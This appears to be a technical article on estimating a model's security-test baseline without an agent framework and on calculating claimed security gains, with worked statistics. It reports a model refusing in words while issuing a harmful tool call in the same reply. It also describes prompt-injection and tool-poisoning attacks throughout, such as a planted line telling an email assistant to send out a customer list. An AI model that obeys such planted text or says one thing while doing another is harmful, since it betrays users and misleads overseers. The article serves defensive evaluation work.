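# Estimating how a model would score without an agent framework, and what the estimate does to claimed security gains

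## Models, agent frameworks and the baseline without a framework

An agent framework is the software around a language model that lets it act on other systems. It supplies tools, prompts, memory and control flow, and sometimes defences. A no-framework baseline is the score the model would get on a set of security tests without the framework. Developers often credit a framework with a security gain, meaning either that attacks succeed less often with it or that the model solves more security tasks with its help. Both claims need a baseline for comparison. Some researchers measure the baseline, while others infer it from direct tests of the model or take it from someone else's paper.

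### The model, the tool loop and the framework

A model takes text in and gives text out. According to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), it has no memory between calls and stops after one answer. It can reach the outside world only by writing a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and the values to run it with. Other software has to run the call.

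OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes tool calling in five steps. An application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs the code for that tool, sends the result back in a second request, and receives either a final answer or another tool call. A tool loop is software that repeats these steps until the model stops calling tools.

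Suppose an assistant has two tools, one that opens documents and one that sends email, and a user asks it to summarise a supplier's report. The model has no direct access to the file or the mail server, so it returns a call to open the file. The application opens the file and passes the text back, and the model writes the summary.

Frameworks build on this loop. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides a full agent run into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simple tool-calling agents skip planning and reflection, while larger frameworks add them, along with memory that lasts between sessions.

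Writers also use "harness" and "scaffold" for all or part of this software, with no settled meaning for either. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes two kinds of harness in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An agent harness is the software that turns a model into an agent, while an evaluation harness assigns the tasks, records what happens and grades it. A baseline without the agent framework still needs the evaluation harness. Anthropic also points out that a test of "an agent" measures the model and harness together, so an agent's score cannot be treated as the model's own.

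### Attacks and scores

Suppose the supplier's report contains a line telling the assistant to email the user's customer list to an outside address. This is prompt injection, the planting of instructions in content an agent reads in order to redirect what it does. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls such attacks "agent hijacking". It traces them to developers building agents that give the model trusted instructions and untrusted data as one input, without clearly separating the two.

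A test pairs a legitimate user task (summarise the report) with an injection task (email the list). Each run of a pair is a trial, and the attack success rate is the share of attack trials that achieve the attacker's stated goal. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark from ETH Zurich, also measures task success in two ways. One is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and the other is the share of attack trials in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Graders should rely on the state of the world after the trial, such as whether the email is in the outbox, and ignore the assistant's account of it.

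An attack success rate means little without the task success rate, because an agent that does nothing also resists every attack. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a transformer model for cybersecurity, compares guarded and unguarded agents on 32 AgentDojo tasks. Without a guard, attackers reached their goal in 16 of 64 trials and the agent completed 23 of the 32 ordinary tasks. One guard cut successful attacks to 4, but completed tasks fell to 13. Another cut successful attacks to 2, and the agent still completed 22 tasks.

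The attack success rate also depends on whether the agent encounters the attack. If an assistant summarises a report from its title without opening the file, an attack planted in the file cannot affect it. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of web agents, therefore labels each trial by exposure to the attack, and treats a low success rate as evidence of robustness only when exposure is high.

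### Five meanings of "without a framework"

The no-framework baseline is the score a model would get without the agent framework, on the same tasks and under the same attacks and scoring rule. In a matched comparison, researchers measure this score by running the model without the framework, keeping the tools and budget the same so that only the framework differs. An estimated baseline is inferred from other data, without running the model this way.

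(The word "baseline" has another use nearby. *LongPIBench* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, has a "no attack" baseline, the rate at which a model happens to meet the attacker's goal with no injection present. For one small DeepSeek model on an email-summary task that rate was 0.02, against 0.36 under the simplest attack. This comparison removes the attack and leaves everything else alone.)

The counterfactual definition doesn't specify what software remains when the framework is removed. A model still needs some to run its tool calls, and authors differ over what they keep. They describe five quite different conditions as the baseline without a framework.

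| Condition | What surrounds the model | Question it answers for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only chat | The prompt and nothing else | Does the model refuse or agree, in words? |
| One API call with tool definitions | A list of tools, but no code to run them | Does the model request the email when the planted text is already in its input? |
| Minimal tool loop | Code that runs each call and returns the result | Does the email leave when the model has tools and little else? |
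| Plain agent | A general-purpose tool loop with its own prompts, and no security-specific parts | What do security-specific parts add to an ordinary agent? |
| Full framework, defences off | Everything except the defence under test | What does the defence add inside this framework? |

The first two conditions are forms of direct model evaluation: the tester sends prompts through the model's programming interface (API), with no agent framework in between. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful requests to eight models in four setups, some of which fall between these two conditions: plain chat, a system prompt that encourages tool use but offers no tools, visible tools with an instruction to answer in conversation, and an instruction to act. A single figure for "the model's refusal rate" therefore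 describes only one of these setups.

In an injection test that uses a single API call, the model can't open the document itself, so the tester must paste the text into the input, and every trial exposes the model to the attack. In a loop, some trials may end before the model opens the document. A single-call baseline can therefore show a higher attack success rate than a loop baseline, even if the model is equally resistant in both.

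*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) uses a minimal tool loop as its baseline. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agent software to outside tools, and tool poisoning is a prompt injection placed in the description or output of such a tool. The study ran 18 models through 12 set-ups against 45 attack scenarios. Eleven set-ups were frameworks, and the twelfth was the raw OpenAI API, a "model-level baseline with no framework layer interposed". The researchers still had to write a harness to connect the API to two tool servers and record an exchange of several turns, so the baseline measured a model in a small loop.

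*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a set of tool definitions and a minimal harness, with no planner, memory or orchestration, and calls the result an agent. This set-up is no richer than the one Shaikh and Montaruli describe as "no framework", so a reader has to check the parts of each set-up rather than rely on its label.

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) uses plain agents as its baseline. It tests three general coding assistants, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, on breaking into 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, with all three running the same GPT-5 model. The paper places such agents between a raw chat completion and a purpose-built security system. However, the baseline also depends on which plain agent is used. On the first pass, Codex solved 70 of the 104 tasks, Pi 58 and OpenCode 57, a difference of up to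 13 tasks without any security-specific components.

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) is a clear example of the last condition. Its baseline is an undefended retrieval system, which looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. Attacks succeeded 73.2% of the time against this baseline and 8.7% of the time with three layers of defence switched on. The difference measures the effect of those layers, but it can't be used to estimate how the models would have fared outside the retrieval system.

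### Why chat alone cannot be the baseline for an action

If an attack succeeds only when the model sends an email, a model in a text-only chat has an attack success rate of zero, whatever it would have done with a mail tool. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that many failures of a standalone model end at its output unless a person or another component acts on it. In an agent, these failures pass into an action loop and change things outside the model.

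A researcher who wants a chat baseline anyway has two options, and neither works well. Using the zero as the baseline makes every framework look harmful, because no framework can score below it. Scoring something else, usually whether the model refuses in words, gives a usable number but measures a different quantity. Rodríguez and colleagues use a second model as judge for their chat conditions and parse the tool calls for their tool conditions. Gupta and colleagues also use a model to classify refusals in text, and use short programs to check each tool call for forbidden actions, such as a request for protected data. Both teams are open about using different measures, since they study the gap between what models say and what they do. Subtracting a framework's attack success rate from a chat compliance rate mixes a change in behaviour with a change in how it is measured.

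A model can even refuse in its text while making a harmful tool call in the same reply. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a genuine refusal in the same turn. A judge reading only the text would have marked those replies as safe.

### The effect of a framework and the effect of a defence inside it

A framework can change an attack success rate without containing any defence. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of their eleven frameworks and found none that deliberately checks tool descriptions for planted instructions. Nine of the twelve set-ups, including the raw API at 25.3%, had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three fell well outside that band:

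- smolagents reached 34.4%, which the authors attribute to the way it presents tools to the model as Python code.
- Pydantic AI came in at 16.6%. It rejects two tools with the same name, and in 250 trials this stopped the run before any call to the model. Without those trials, 123 successes in 492 remain, or 25.0%, close to the rest. (That figure is rough, since dropping trials also changes the mix of scenarios.)
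- AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%. The models still produced the malicious calls, but AG2's executor rarely completed them.

The effect of a framework is the difference between the model in a minimal loop and the model in that framework. The effect of a defence is the difference between the same framework with and without the defence. If a developer adds a filter to smolagents that lowers its rate to 25.3%, the gain is 9.1 percentage points against smolagents without the filter. Against the raw API the gain is zero, because the filter has only undone the increase the framework caused. Both figures are correct, and a paper that reports one without naming its baseline leaves the reader to guess which comparison it made.

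AG2 shows the reverse. Its rate is 20.7 points below the raw API's. That drop would be a good result for many purpose-built defences, but it comes from a quirk of execution. The paper warns against treating AG2 as a hardened framework, since connecting the tools differently would let the same calls through.

### Fewer successful attacks, or more security tasks solved

Protecting an agent is different from using one for security work. The survey of 274 papers by Shahriar and colleagues covers applications in one part and threats and defences in others. A gain for the email assistant is a lower attack success rate, while a gain for a penetration-testing framework, which probes a system for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, is more tasks solved.

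A baseline set too high therefore makes a protective gain look larger and a task-solving gain look smaller. The zero baseline from text-only chat is most misleading for task-solving gains. A chat model cannot interact with a web application, so it solves none of the 104 tasks, and the framework's entire score is counted as a gain.

A low score for the bare model on security tasks is also ambiguous, because the model may have been unable to do the tasks or may have refused them. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the offensive capability of many agent systems to the scaffold, and note that the base model often refuses the same task when prompted directly. This supports giving the framework some credit, though perhaps less than it first appears. In tests by Dhakal and colleagues, a general coding assistant with no security-specific parts solved 70 of 104 tasks, so an ordinary tool loop may be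 enough for much of what seems to require a specialised scaffold.

### Why authors estimate a baseline they could run

Cost is the obvious reason not to test an extra set-up, but it is a weak reason for a small study. Dhakal and colleagues paid $27.71 for one pass of Codex over the 104 tasks, and about $12 for a pass of OpenCode or Pi. Cost is a stronger reason for large grids such as Shaikh and Montaruli's, where each extra set-up adds 810 trials, one for every pairing of model and scenario.

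Access is a harder problem. *AgentDojo* reports its additional experiments on attacks and defences for GPT-4o alone, partly because rate limits on Claude Opus, a model of comparable ability on the benchmark, ruled out in-depth analysis. Four of Shaikh and Montaruli's twelve set-ups also did not support the newer OpenAI interface that GPT-5.5 needed, which left gaps in their results. OpenAI now requires the same interface for tool calls with GPT-6 Astra. An outsider checking a company's claim about its own product may be able to call the model but lack the product's private tools.

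Researchers can't rerun some models in the form originally tested. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* tested 2023 versions of GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and PaLM 2, and a researcher can add a missing baseline for them only while their providers still serve those versions. A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Eight of the 18 model identifiers in Shaikh and Montaruli's study carry no date, so a baseline run next year under those names might test different models.

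## How a security gain is calculated from the baseline

A protective framework's security gain is calculated from b, the attack success rate in the baseline, and f, the rate with the framework. Developers combine the two in several ways, and an error in b distorts some of the results far more than others.

### Absolute gain, relative reduction and odds ratio

The absolute gain is b − f, in percentage points. The relative reduction is 1 − f/b, the share of the baseline attack success rate that the framework removes. The odds ratio compares odds, meaning the number of successful attacks for each failed one:

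odds ratio = [f / (1 − f)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

A value of 1 means that the framework changes nothing, and a value below 1 means that fewer attacks succeed with it.

Suppose a filter lowers the email assistant's attack success rate from 40% to 10%. The absolute gain is 30 points, the relative reduction is 75% and the odds ratio is 0.17. A filter that lowers the rate from 4% to 1% has the same relative reduction, but it stops 3 attacks in every 100 instead of 30. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) show the same pattern in medical data in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*. A blood-pressure treatment cut the risk of stroke by 40% in patients at moderate risk and in patients at mild risk, but this was a drop of 8 percentage points for the moderate-risk patients and only 0.6 for the mild-risk patients. They cite studies in which the choice of scale changed how readily physicians would treat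 a patient, and they note that health authorities advise reporting both absolute and relative measures, which is good advice for security gains too.

The relative figure also depends on which outcome a developer counts. When the rate falls from 40% to 10%, successful attacks drop by 75%, while resisted attacks rise from 60% to 90%, an increase of only 50%. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting the other outcome only inverts it, from 1/6 to 6. But it is easily mistaken for f/b, and reading 0.17 that way gives a reduction of 83% instead of the correct 75%. The odds ratio is close to f/b only when both rates are low.

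If a security framework scores f and the baseline score is b, the absolute gain is f − b and the relative gain is f/b − 1. On the 104 web applications that Dhakal and colleagues used, Codex solved 70 and OpenCode solved 57. A specialised framework that solved 80 would have a relative gain of 14% over Codex and 40% over OpenCode.

### A fall from 73.2% to 8.7%

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports an 88.1% reduction, which matches the formula's result, 1 − 8.7/73.2 = 0.881. The absolute gain is 64.5 points and the odds ratio is 0.035.

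This baseline was measured rather than estimated. Seven models ran in the same retrieval system in four configurations, starting with no defences and then adding a content filter, prompt guardrails and a check on responses. The 847 test cases cover five kinds of attack, and 73.2% is the plain average of the five rates, which range from 62.3% to 84.7%. Weighting the rates by number of cases would give 73.4%, so the choice hardly matters here. The paper's introduction gives a different headline figure, 89.4% "attack mitigation", without deriving it. An f of 8.7% and a baseline of about 82% would give that figure. The most vulnerable of the seven models, Mistral 7B, had a baseline of 82.3%, which may be a coincidence.

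Each layer's gain can also be measured against the configuration before it. The filter lowered the rate from 73.2% to 41.0%, the guardrails lowered it to 23.4%, and the response check lowered it to 8.7%. The response check has the smallest absolute gain, 14.7 points, but the largest relative reduction, 63%, because its baseline was only 23.4%.

The 88.1% applies only to the retrieval system, and the bare models' baseline on these attacks could be quite different. If f stays at 8.7%, the gain changes with the baseline as follows.

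| Baseline b | Absolute gain (points) | Relative reduction | Odds ratio | Change in relative reduction per point of b (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.2% | 64.5 | 88% | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 31.3 | 78% | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 11.3 | 57% | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| 8.7% | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 11.5 |
| 5% | −3.7 | −74% | 1.81 | 34.8 |

The absolute gain changes by one point for every point of error in the baseline b. The relative reduction, 1 − f/b, changes at the rate f/b², its derivative with respect to b, so the same error has a much larger effect when the baseline is low. A one-point error barely changes the relative reduction at a baseline of 73.2%, but changes it by about two points at 20%. If the true baseline is below f, the gain becomes negative. A true baseline of 5% would mean that the framework raised the attack success rate by 74%.

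These recalculations keep f fixed because it was measured and only b is in doubt. They don't predict how the same defences would affect a more resistant model, whose f would probably be lower too. In the study, the more vulnerable models had larger absolute gains, while the relative reduction was similar across all seven.

### The break-even baseline

A reader who doubts b can ask how low it could be before the claim fails. A claim of "at least x" holds when 1 − f/b is x or more, which rearranges to

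b ≥ f / (1 − x)

The right-hand side is the break-even baseline. When f is 8.7%, a claim of "at least 80%" requires a baseline of at least 43.5%, "at least half" requires 17.4%, and "at least 90%" requires 87%. A claim of 95% would require a baseline of 174%, which is impossible because b cannot exceed 100%. The same limit means the relative reduction cannot exceed 1 − f, which is 91.3% here.

This check is convenient when a paper has borrowed its baseline, because the reader only needs to know whether b is likely to be above the break-even point. Someone who is sure that more than half of these attacks would succeed against the bare models can accept "at least 80%" without an exact value for b.

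The condition reverses for frameworks that solve tasks. A claim of "at least x more" then holds only if b is at most f / (1 + x). If a framework solves 80 of 104 tasks and its developer claims that it solves at least 25% more than a plain agent, the claim holds only if the plain agent solved 64 or fewer. It would hold against OpenCode's 57 but not against Codex's 70.

### Sampling error in the two rates

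Even a baseline that researchers run themselves is uncertain, because they test a limited number of attacks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats test questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population. For a prompt-injection test, that population is all the attacks of the same kind that the researchers might have written. A different sample of those attacks would have given a somewhat different baseline rate.

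The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty for a single rate, and one of the methods that Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, packages as software for comparing models. If p is the observed rate in n trials and z is 1.96, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Unlike the simplest textbook interval, this interval never extends below zero, and it keeps a sensible width when no attack succeeds. With 847 trials, it runs from 70.1% to 76.1% around the 73.2% baseline and from 7.0% to 10.8% around the defended rate.

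The relative reduction needs an interval of its own. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of f/b, since ratios are lopsided and their logarithms less so. If the two conditions are independent samples, with n_f trials in one and n_b in the other, then approximately

variance of log(f/b) = (1 − f)/(n_f × f) + (1 − b)/(n_b × b)

If s is the square root of this variance, the 95% interval for f/b runs from (f/b) × e^(−1.96s) to (f/b) × e^(1.96s). Subtracting each end from 1 gives the interval for the relative reduction. With 847 trials in each condition, the 88.1% reduction has an interval of 85% to 90%. About 97% of the variance comes from the f term, because the rarer event has the larger proportional error. Small counts make the interval much wider. One guard in *CT0* cut successful attacks from 16 in 64 trials to 4 in 64, a 75% reduction with an interval of 29% to 91%.

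The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but the paper's 847 cases are not, because 647 of them are variations on the other 200. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for such families of related cases, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a family are. If all variations of a case succeeded or failed together, the 847 trials would give about as much information as 200 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 81% to 92%. The paper reports no intervals and doesn't give the data needed to estimate ρ.

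### Paired tests for matched runs

The variance formula treats the baseline and framework runs as independent samples. In a matched comparison, each attack runs once without the framework and once with it, and much of the variation comes from differences between attacks. A clumsy injection may fail both times and a well-disguised one may succeed both times, and neither result helps distinguish the two conditions.

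McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs, the attacks with different outcomes in the two conditions. Let u be the number that succeed only without the framework and v the number that succeed only with it. The absolute gain is (u − v)/n. If the framework made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one in u + v tosses. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses this test rather than an unpaired one to compare two models word by word, because it controls for the difficulty of each item.

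Suppose 30 of 100 attacks succeed without a framework and 20 of the same 100 succeed with it. An unpaired test of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.10, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of a difference. McNemar's test instead pairs the two results for each attack. If 12 attacks succeeded only without the framework and 2 only with it, the test gives a p-value of 0.013. If those counts were 25 and 15, the totals would be the same but the p-value would be about 0.15. Pairing helps when mostly the same attacks succeed in both conditions.

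Studies with several models can get a similar benefit by resampling. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, resamples its 90 test cases with replacement 10,000 times and recalculates the rates each time. It keeps all versions of a case together and uses the same draws for every defence and for the condition without a defence. The resulting interval for the difference accounts for both the pairing and the grouping of related trials.

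None of these methods work with an estimated baseline, because it has no outcomes for individual attacks. Chandrahas had a similar problem with a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions. The table gave only each model's total accuracy, so he had to use unpaired tests, which are less powerful. Three of the eight gaps between models with neighbouring scores were not statistically significant.

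### One successful attack in 43

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026), an audit of faults in agent-security tests, reports a case in which the relative reduction is almost uninformative. Shaw tested the model gpt-5.6-terra on 43 attacks, first undefended and then with each of three defences. One attack succeeded without a defence. None succeeded with a "capability router", which gives the model only the tools that the user's request needs, so the formula gives a 100% reduction. The other two defences each let one attack through, so their reduction is zero, although their results differ from the router's by only one attack.

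The Wilson intervals are 0.4% to 12.1% for the undefended model and 0% to 8.2% with the router. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, but Fisher's exact test, an unpaired test suited to small counts, gives a p-value of 1.0. McNemar's test gives the same p-value because there is only one discordant pair. The formula for the variance of log(f/b) can't be used here because it divides by f, which is zero. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each condition, but the interval for f/b then runs from a 99% reduction to an eightfold increase.

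No defence could have done better on this test, because only one attack succeeded against the undefended model. McNemar's test needs at least six discordant pairs, all in the defence's favour, for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Shaw therefore does not call any of the three defences best. None of the 43 attacks succeeded against the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, even without a defence, so its relative reduction is 1 − 0/0, which is undefined.

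Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Shaw calculated before the runs that detecting a fall from 60% to 35% with 80% power takes 62 attacks per condition. The usual formula for two proportions, with m as the midpoint of b and f, is

n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(b(1 − b) + f(1 − f))]² / (b − f)²

The formula gives 61.4 for these rates, which rounds up to 62 attacks per condition. With 43 attacks, the success rate would have to fall from 60% to about 30% for the change to be detectable. However, the observed baseline was 2.3%, and by the same formula, detecting even the complete elimination of successful attacks from that baseline would take more than 300 attacks per condition.

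The number of prompts needed to detect an improvement rises very quickly as the baseline falls. Kaur estimates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires 4,670 prompts per condition. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memory, used 40 runs per condition, which gave it a power of only 0.21 to tell a rate of 0% from one of 10%. The paper set that number to detect defences that stop nearly everything, and it warns against reading much into a null result for a partial defence. As models become more resistant without any framework, developers will need far larger tests to show that a framework adds protection.

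### Systematic error and a range of baselines

More trials reduce sampling error, but they do not correct an estimated baseline that is wrong for other reasons. If the estimate exceeds the true b by an amount d, it inflates the relative reduction by fd / [b(b + d)]. If the true baseline in the worked case were 40% and the estimate were 73.2%, the error would add 9.9 percentage points to the relative reduction. By comparison, moving b across its whole Wilson interval, from 70.1% to 76.1%, changes the reduction only from 87.6% to 88.6%.

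*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates these problems into reliability, which concerns sampling variation, and validity, which concerns bias and mismeasurement. Its example is a medical study that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. A large enough sample would make the difference statistically significant, but the comparison still would not show which treatment is better. Comparing a chat model's compliance rate with an agent's attack success rate is the same kind of mismatch. Chandrahas similarly acknowledges that his software computes correctly from the scores it receives but cannot correct for differences in how people obtained them.

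When b is an estimate, it is more honest to report the range of gains across plausible baselines. The relative reduction always rises with b, so it only needs to be calculated at the two ends of the range. Suppose the evidence supports a baseline between 40% and 73.2% for the bare models. With f at 8.7%, the relative reduction is between 78% and 88%, and the absolute gain is between 31.3 and 64.5 points.

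The same range can include sampling error in f. The low end combines the lowest plausible b with the top of f's Wilson interval, which gives a reduction of 1 − 10.8/40, or 73%. The high end combines the highest plausible b with the bottom of that interval, which gives 90%. In percentage points, the reduction ranges from 29 to 66. From these figures, a developer could claim a reduction of "at least 70%" but not "at least 80%", because the break-even baseline for 80% rises to 54% when f is 10.8%, and b could be as low as 40%.

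The limits on b are a judgement, so this range is not a 95% confidence interval. The developer should publish the limits with the reasons for choosing them. A reader who thinks 40% is too generous can then use 20% instead, which lowers the cautious figure to 46%.

### Averages over several models

Many studies report a single gain for several models. Colnet and colleagues point out that the average of several differences equals the difference of the averages, but that this doesn't hold for ratios. For example, three models might each face 50 attacks with and without the same defence.

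| Model | Baseline | With framework | Absolute gain (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% (40 of 50) | 8% (4 of 50) | 72 | 90% |
| B | 10% (5 of 50) | 8% (4 of 50) | 2 | 20% |
| C | 2% (1 of 50) | 4% (2 of 50) | −2 | −100% |
| Average | 30.7% | 6.7% | 24 | 3% |

Averaging the three relative reductions gives 3%. Dividing the average rates gives 1 − 6.7/30.7, or 78%, which matches the drop in total successful attacks from 46 to 10 under the defence. The 3% figure gives each model equal weight, so one extra successful attack on model C almost cancels the large improvement on model A. If C had resisted every attack in the baseline, its relative reduction would be undefined. Leaving such models out would remove the most resistant ones from the average.

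Colnet and colleagues also show that weighting each model's relative reduction by its baseline recovers the 78%, which reconciles the two calculations. Errors in b affect the unweighted average more, because it gives full weight to models with low baselines, where f/b² is largest.

When baselines are similar, averaging the relative reductions gives nearly the same result as calculating one reduction from the average rates. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, the two methods give 87.9% and 88.1% across five kinds of attack. Odds ratios can mislead even then. In a constructed example from Colnet and colleagues, a drug has an odds ratio of 0.17 among both women and men, but 0.26 for everyone together. *Beyond Instruction Override* avoids both difficulties by calculating each model's attack success rate, averaging the rates with equal weight and reporting the difference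 from no defence in percentage points.

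## Methods for estimating a baseline that was not run

Suppose a developer tests a filter for the email assistant and finds that 10% of attacks still succeed (f = 10%). To calculate the filter's gain, the developer also needs b, the attack success rate of the same model in a minimal tool loop, but has never run that loop. Six methods can estimate b. The easiest is to use a published figure from other work, and the most reliable is to run the loop on a small sample. For the same f, the choice of method can change the filter's estimated relative reduction in attack success by tens of percentage points.

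### Proxy scores

The simplest estimate comes from testing the model directly. The developer sends the attacks to the model as prompts and uses the share it complies with as b. If the model complies with 30% of the attacks, the filter's relative reduction is 1 − 10/30, or 67%.

This assumes that the model carries out attacks in a loop as often as it complies with them in a direct prompt. Only the two rates have to match, so if ten attacks work only in chat and ten others only in the loop, the errors cancel and b is still correct. The chat results alone can't show whether this has happened.

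A baseline estimated from chat scores can be too low or too high. Shahriar and colleagues report that refusal training doesn't reliably carry over from chat to agents, which would make a chat-based b too low. Figures from the security company Snyk suggest it could also be too high. *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, by Hofer, Fischer and Baader, scores models from 0 to 1,000, with higher scores meaning more risk. In August 2026, GPT 5.6 Terra scored 152 as a chatbot and between 91 and 108 in three agent settings. The tasks differ between settings and the scores also reflect how serious each harm would be, so the gap doesn't show that the same attack works better in chat. Still, these findings make any fixed correction, such as adding ten points to every chat score, hard to justify.

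### Tests of a single moment in a run

A closer proxy gives the model everything it would see in an agent and omits only the loop. This is possible because a model has no memory between calls, so each call's input contains all the information it will use. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) calls such a test a threat snapshot. It consists of the full input at one point in an agent's run, a rule for inserting the attack, and a scoring function that rates the model's next output from 0 to 1.

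For the email assistant, the developer could freeze the run just after the application opens the supplier's report. The input would contain the system prompt, the user's request, the tool definitions and the report with its planted line. The developer would then call the model once, without running any tools, and check whether the reply includes a call to email the customer list.

Bazinska and colleagues used this method to build the b³ benchmark, which covers ten invented agents, including a travel planner, a code reviewer and a corporate email assistant. They collected attacks through an online game in which 947 people tried to break the agents, each playing against one of seven models. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers replayed these against all seven models and kept the 210 strongest. They then scored 34 models (31 in the first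 version of the paper), running each attack five times at each of three levels of protection. This produces 3,150 scored outputs per model, which takes little compute compared with running ten complete agents.

A developer can't use a model's b³ score directly as b. The score is an average of ratings, some of which give partial credit, such as for leaking part of a chat history, whereas an attack success rate would need a threshold for success. The overall score also averages three levels of protection, one of which calls the model a second time as a judge. Only the level with minimal security instructions is suitable for a baseline without defences. The published confidence intervals are also too narrow for this purpose, because the resampling keeps the attacks fixed and captures only the variation between repeated runs.

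The larger problem is that a snapshot leaves out what happens before and after the step it captures. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that a snapshot can't measure how likely an agent is to retrieve a poisoned document. They also argue that a model that is weak in single-step tests will be weak over several steps. This is plausible as a ranking of models, but it doesn't mean the attack success rate stays the same from one step to the next.

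Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, measured how much it can change. They studied a research assistant from NVIDIA that summarises its sources, refines the summary and then writes a final report. They inserted attacks either in the user's request or in the search results, and scored every run at all three stages, for a total of 2,310 runs. For attacks in the search results, the average risk score fell from 0.38 at the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. For attacks in the user's request, it rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. (The paper describes the two later stages as reducing the risk from search results by 68% and 65%. The scores fit only if those percentages are the share of risk that remained after each stage.)

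If these scores were attack success rates, a single-state test at the first summary would give a b of 38% and a relative reduction from the filter of 74%, while one at the final report would give 17% and 41%. The size of the drop probably depends on this assistant, since a minimal loop has no stages that repeatedly rewrite the text.

Later steps can also add successful attacks. Hofer and colleagues criticise b³ for grading only the next tool call, because this misses harmful calls that come several steps later, reach the same result through a different tool or cause damage as a side effect. Snyk runs a competing evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the criticism follows from how snapshots work.

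### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Composition breaks an attack into steps, estimates a success rate for each and multiplies them. For the email assistant, the model must read the planted line, follow it and turn it into a valid tool call, and the application must then run the call:

b = P(read) × P(followed, if read) × P(valid call, if followed) × P(executed, if valid)

With rates of 0.95, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90, b is 0.21 and the filter's relative reduction is about 51%. The chat proxy also uses 0.30, so the other three steps lower the baseline by about nine percentage points and the claimed reduction by about 16.

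Exposure labels like those in *From Monoliths to Swarms* give the first rate, and a single-state test gives the second. Logs from the framework can also help if they record where each attack failed. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) points out that an attack success rate doesn't distinguish between a model that recognised an attack and software that blocked it, so the paper sorts outcomes by the layer responsible. Suppose the log shows that 10 of 100 attacks succeeded and that a filter blocked 25 more after the model had made the harmful call. Without the filter, up to 35 would have succeeded. This estimates the rate for the full framework with its defences off, which may differ from the rate in a minimal loop.

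The formula is exact if each step's rate is measured only on trials that passed the previous step. Developers who use composition usually can't measure rates this way because they test the steps separately, so they have to assume that attacks that pass one step are as likely as others to pass the next.

Multiplying the average rates for opening a document and following its planted instruction can give a baseline that is far off. Suppose half of the planted instructions are blunt and the model follows 10% of those it reads, while the other half are well disguised and it follows 50%. The average is 30%, so if the agent opens half of all the documents, the estimated baseline is 15%. Yet with the same averages, the true rate is 23% if the agent opens 90% of the documents with disguised instructions and 10% of the others, and 7% if those proportions are reversed.

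Independence also matters when an attacker has several chances. Suppose the assistant reads ten poisoned documents during a task and each has a 5% chance of hijacking it. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 0.40

If they are fully dependent, so that all ten succeed or all ten fail, the probability is still 5%. This could happen if the documents contain the same text and the model nearly always responds to it in the same way. If f is 10%, the filter removes three quarters of successful attacks relative to a baseline of 40%, but doubles them relative to a baseline of 5%.

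Real attacks probably fall between these extremes. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, 19 of 22 attack scenarios succeeded at least once in 105 runs, including some with very low average scores. Under full dependence, each scenario would have succeeded every time or never.

In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) define the success rate of a chained attack as the product of the rates for its stages, each conditional on the one before. A product of probabilities can't exceed its first factor, so adding stages should never make an attack more successful. In one of their set-ups, however, the rate rose from 35% for one-step attacks to 95% for five-step attacks. The extra steps may have given the attacker more chances, since at least one of five independent chances at 35% would succeed 88% of the time. An estimate of b made by multiplying the rates for five stages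 would have been far off.
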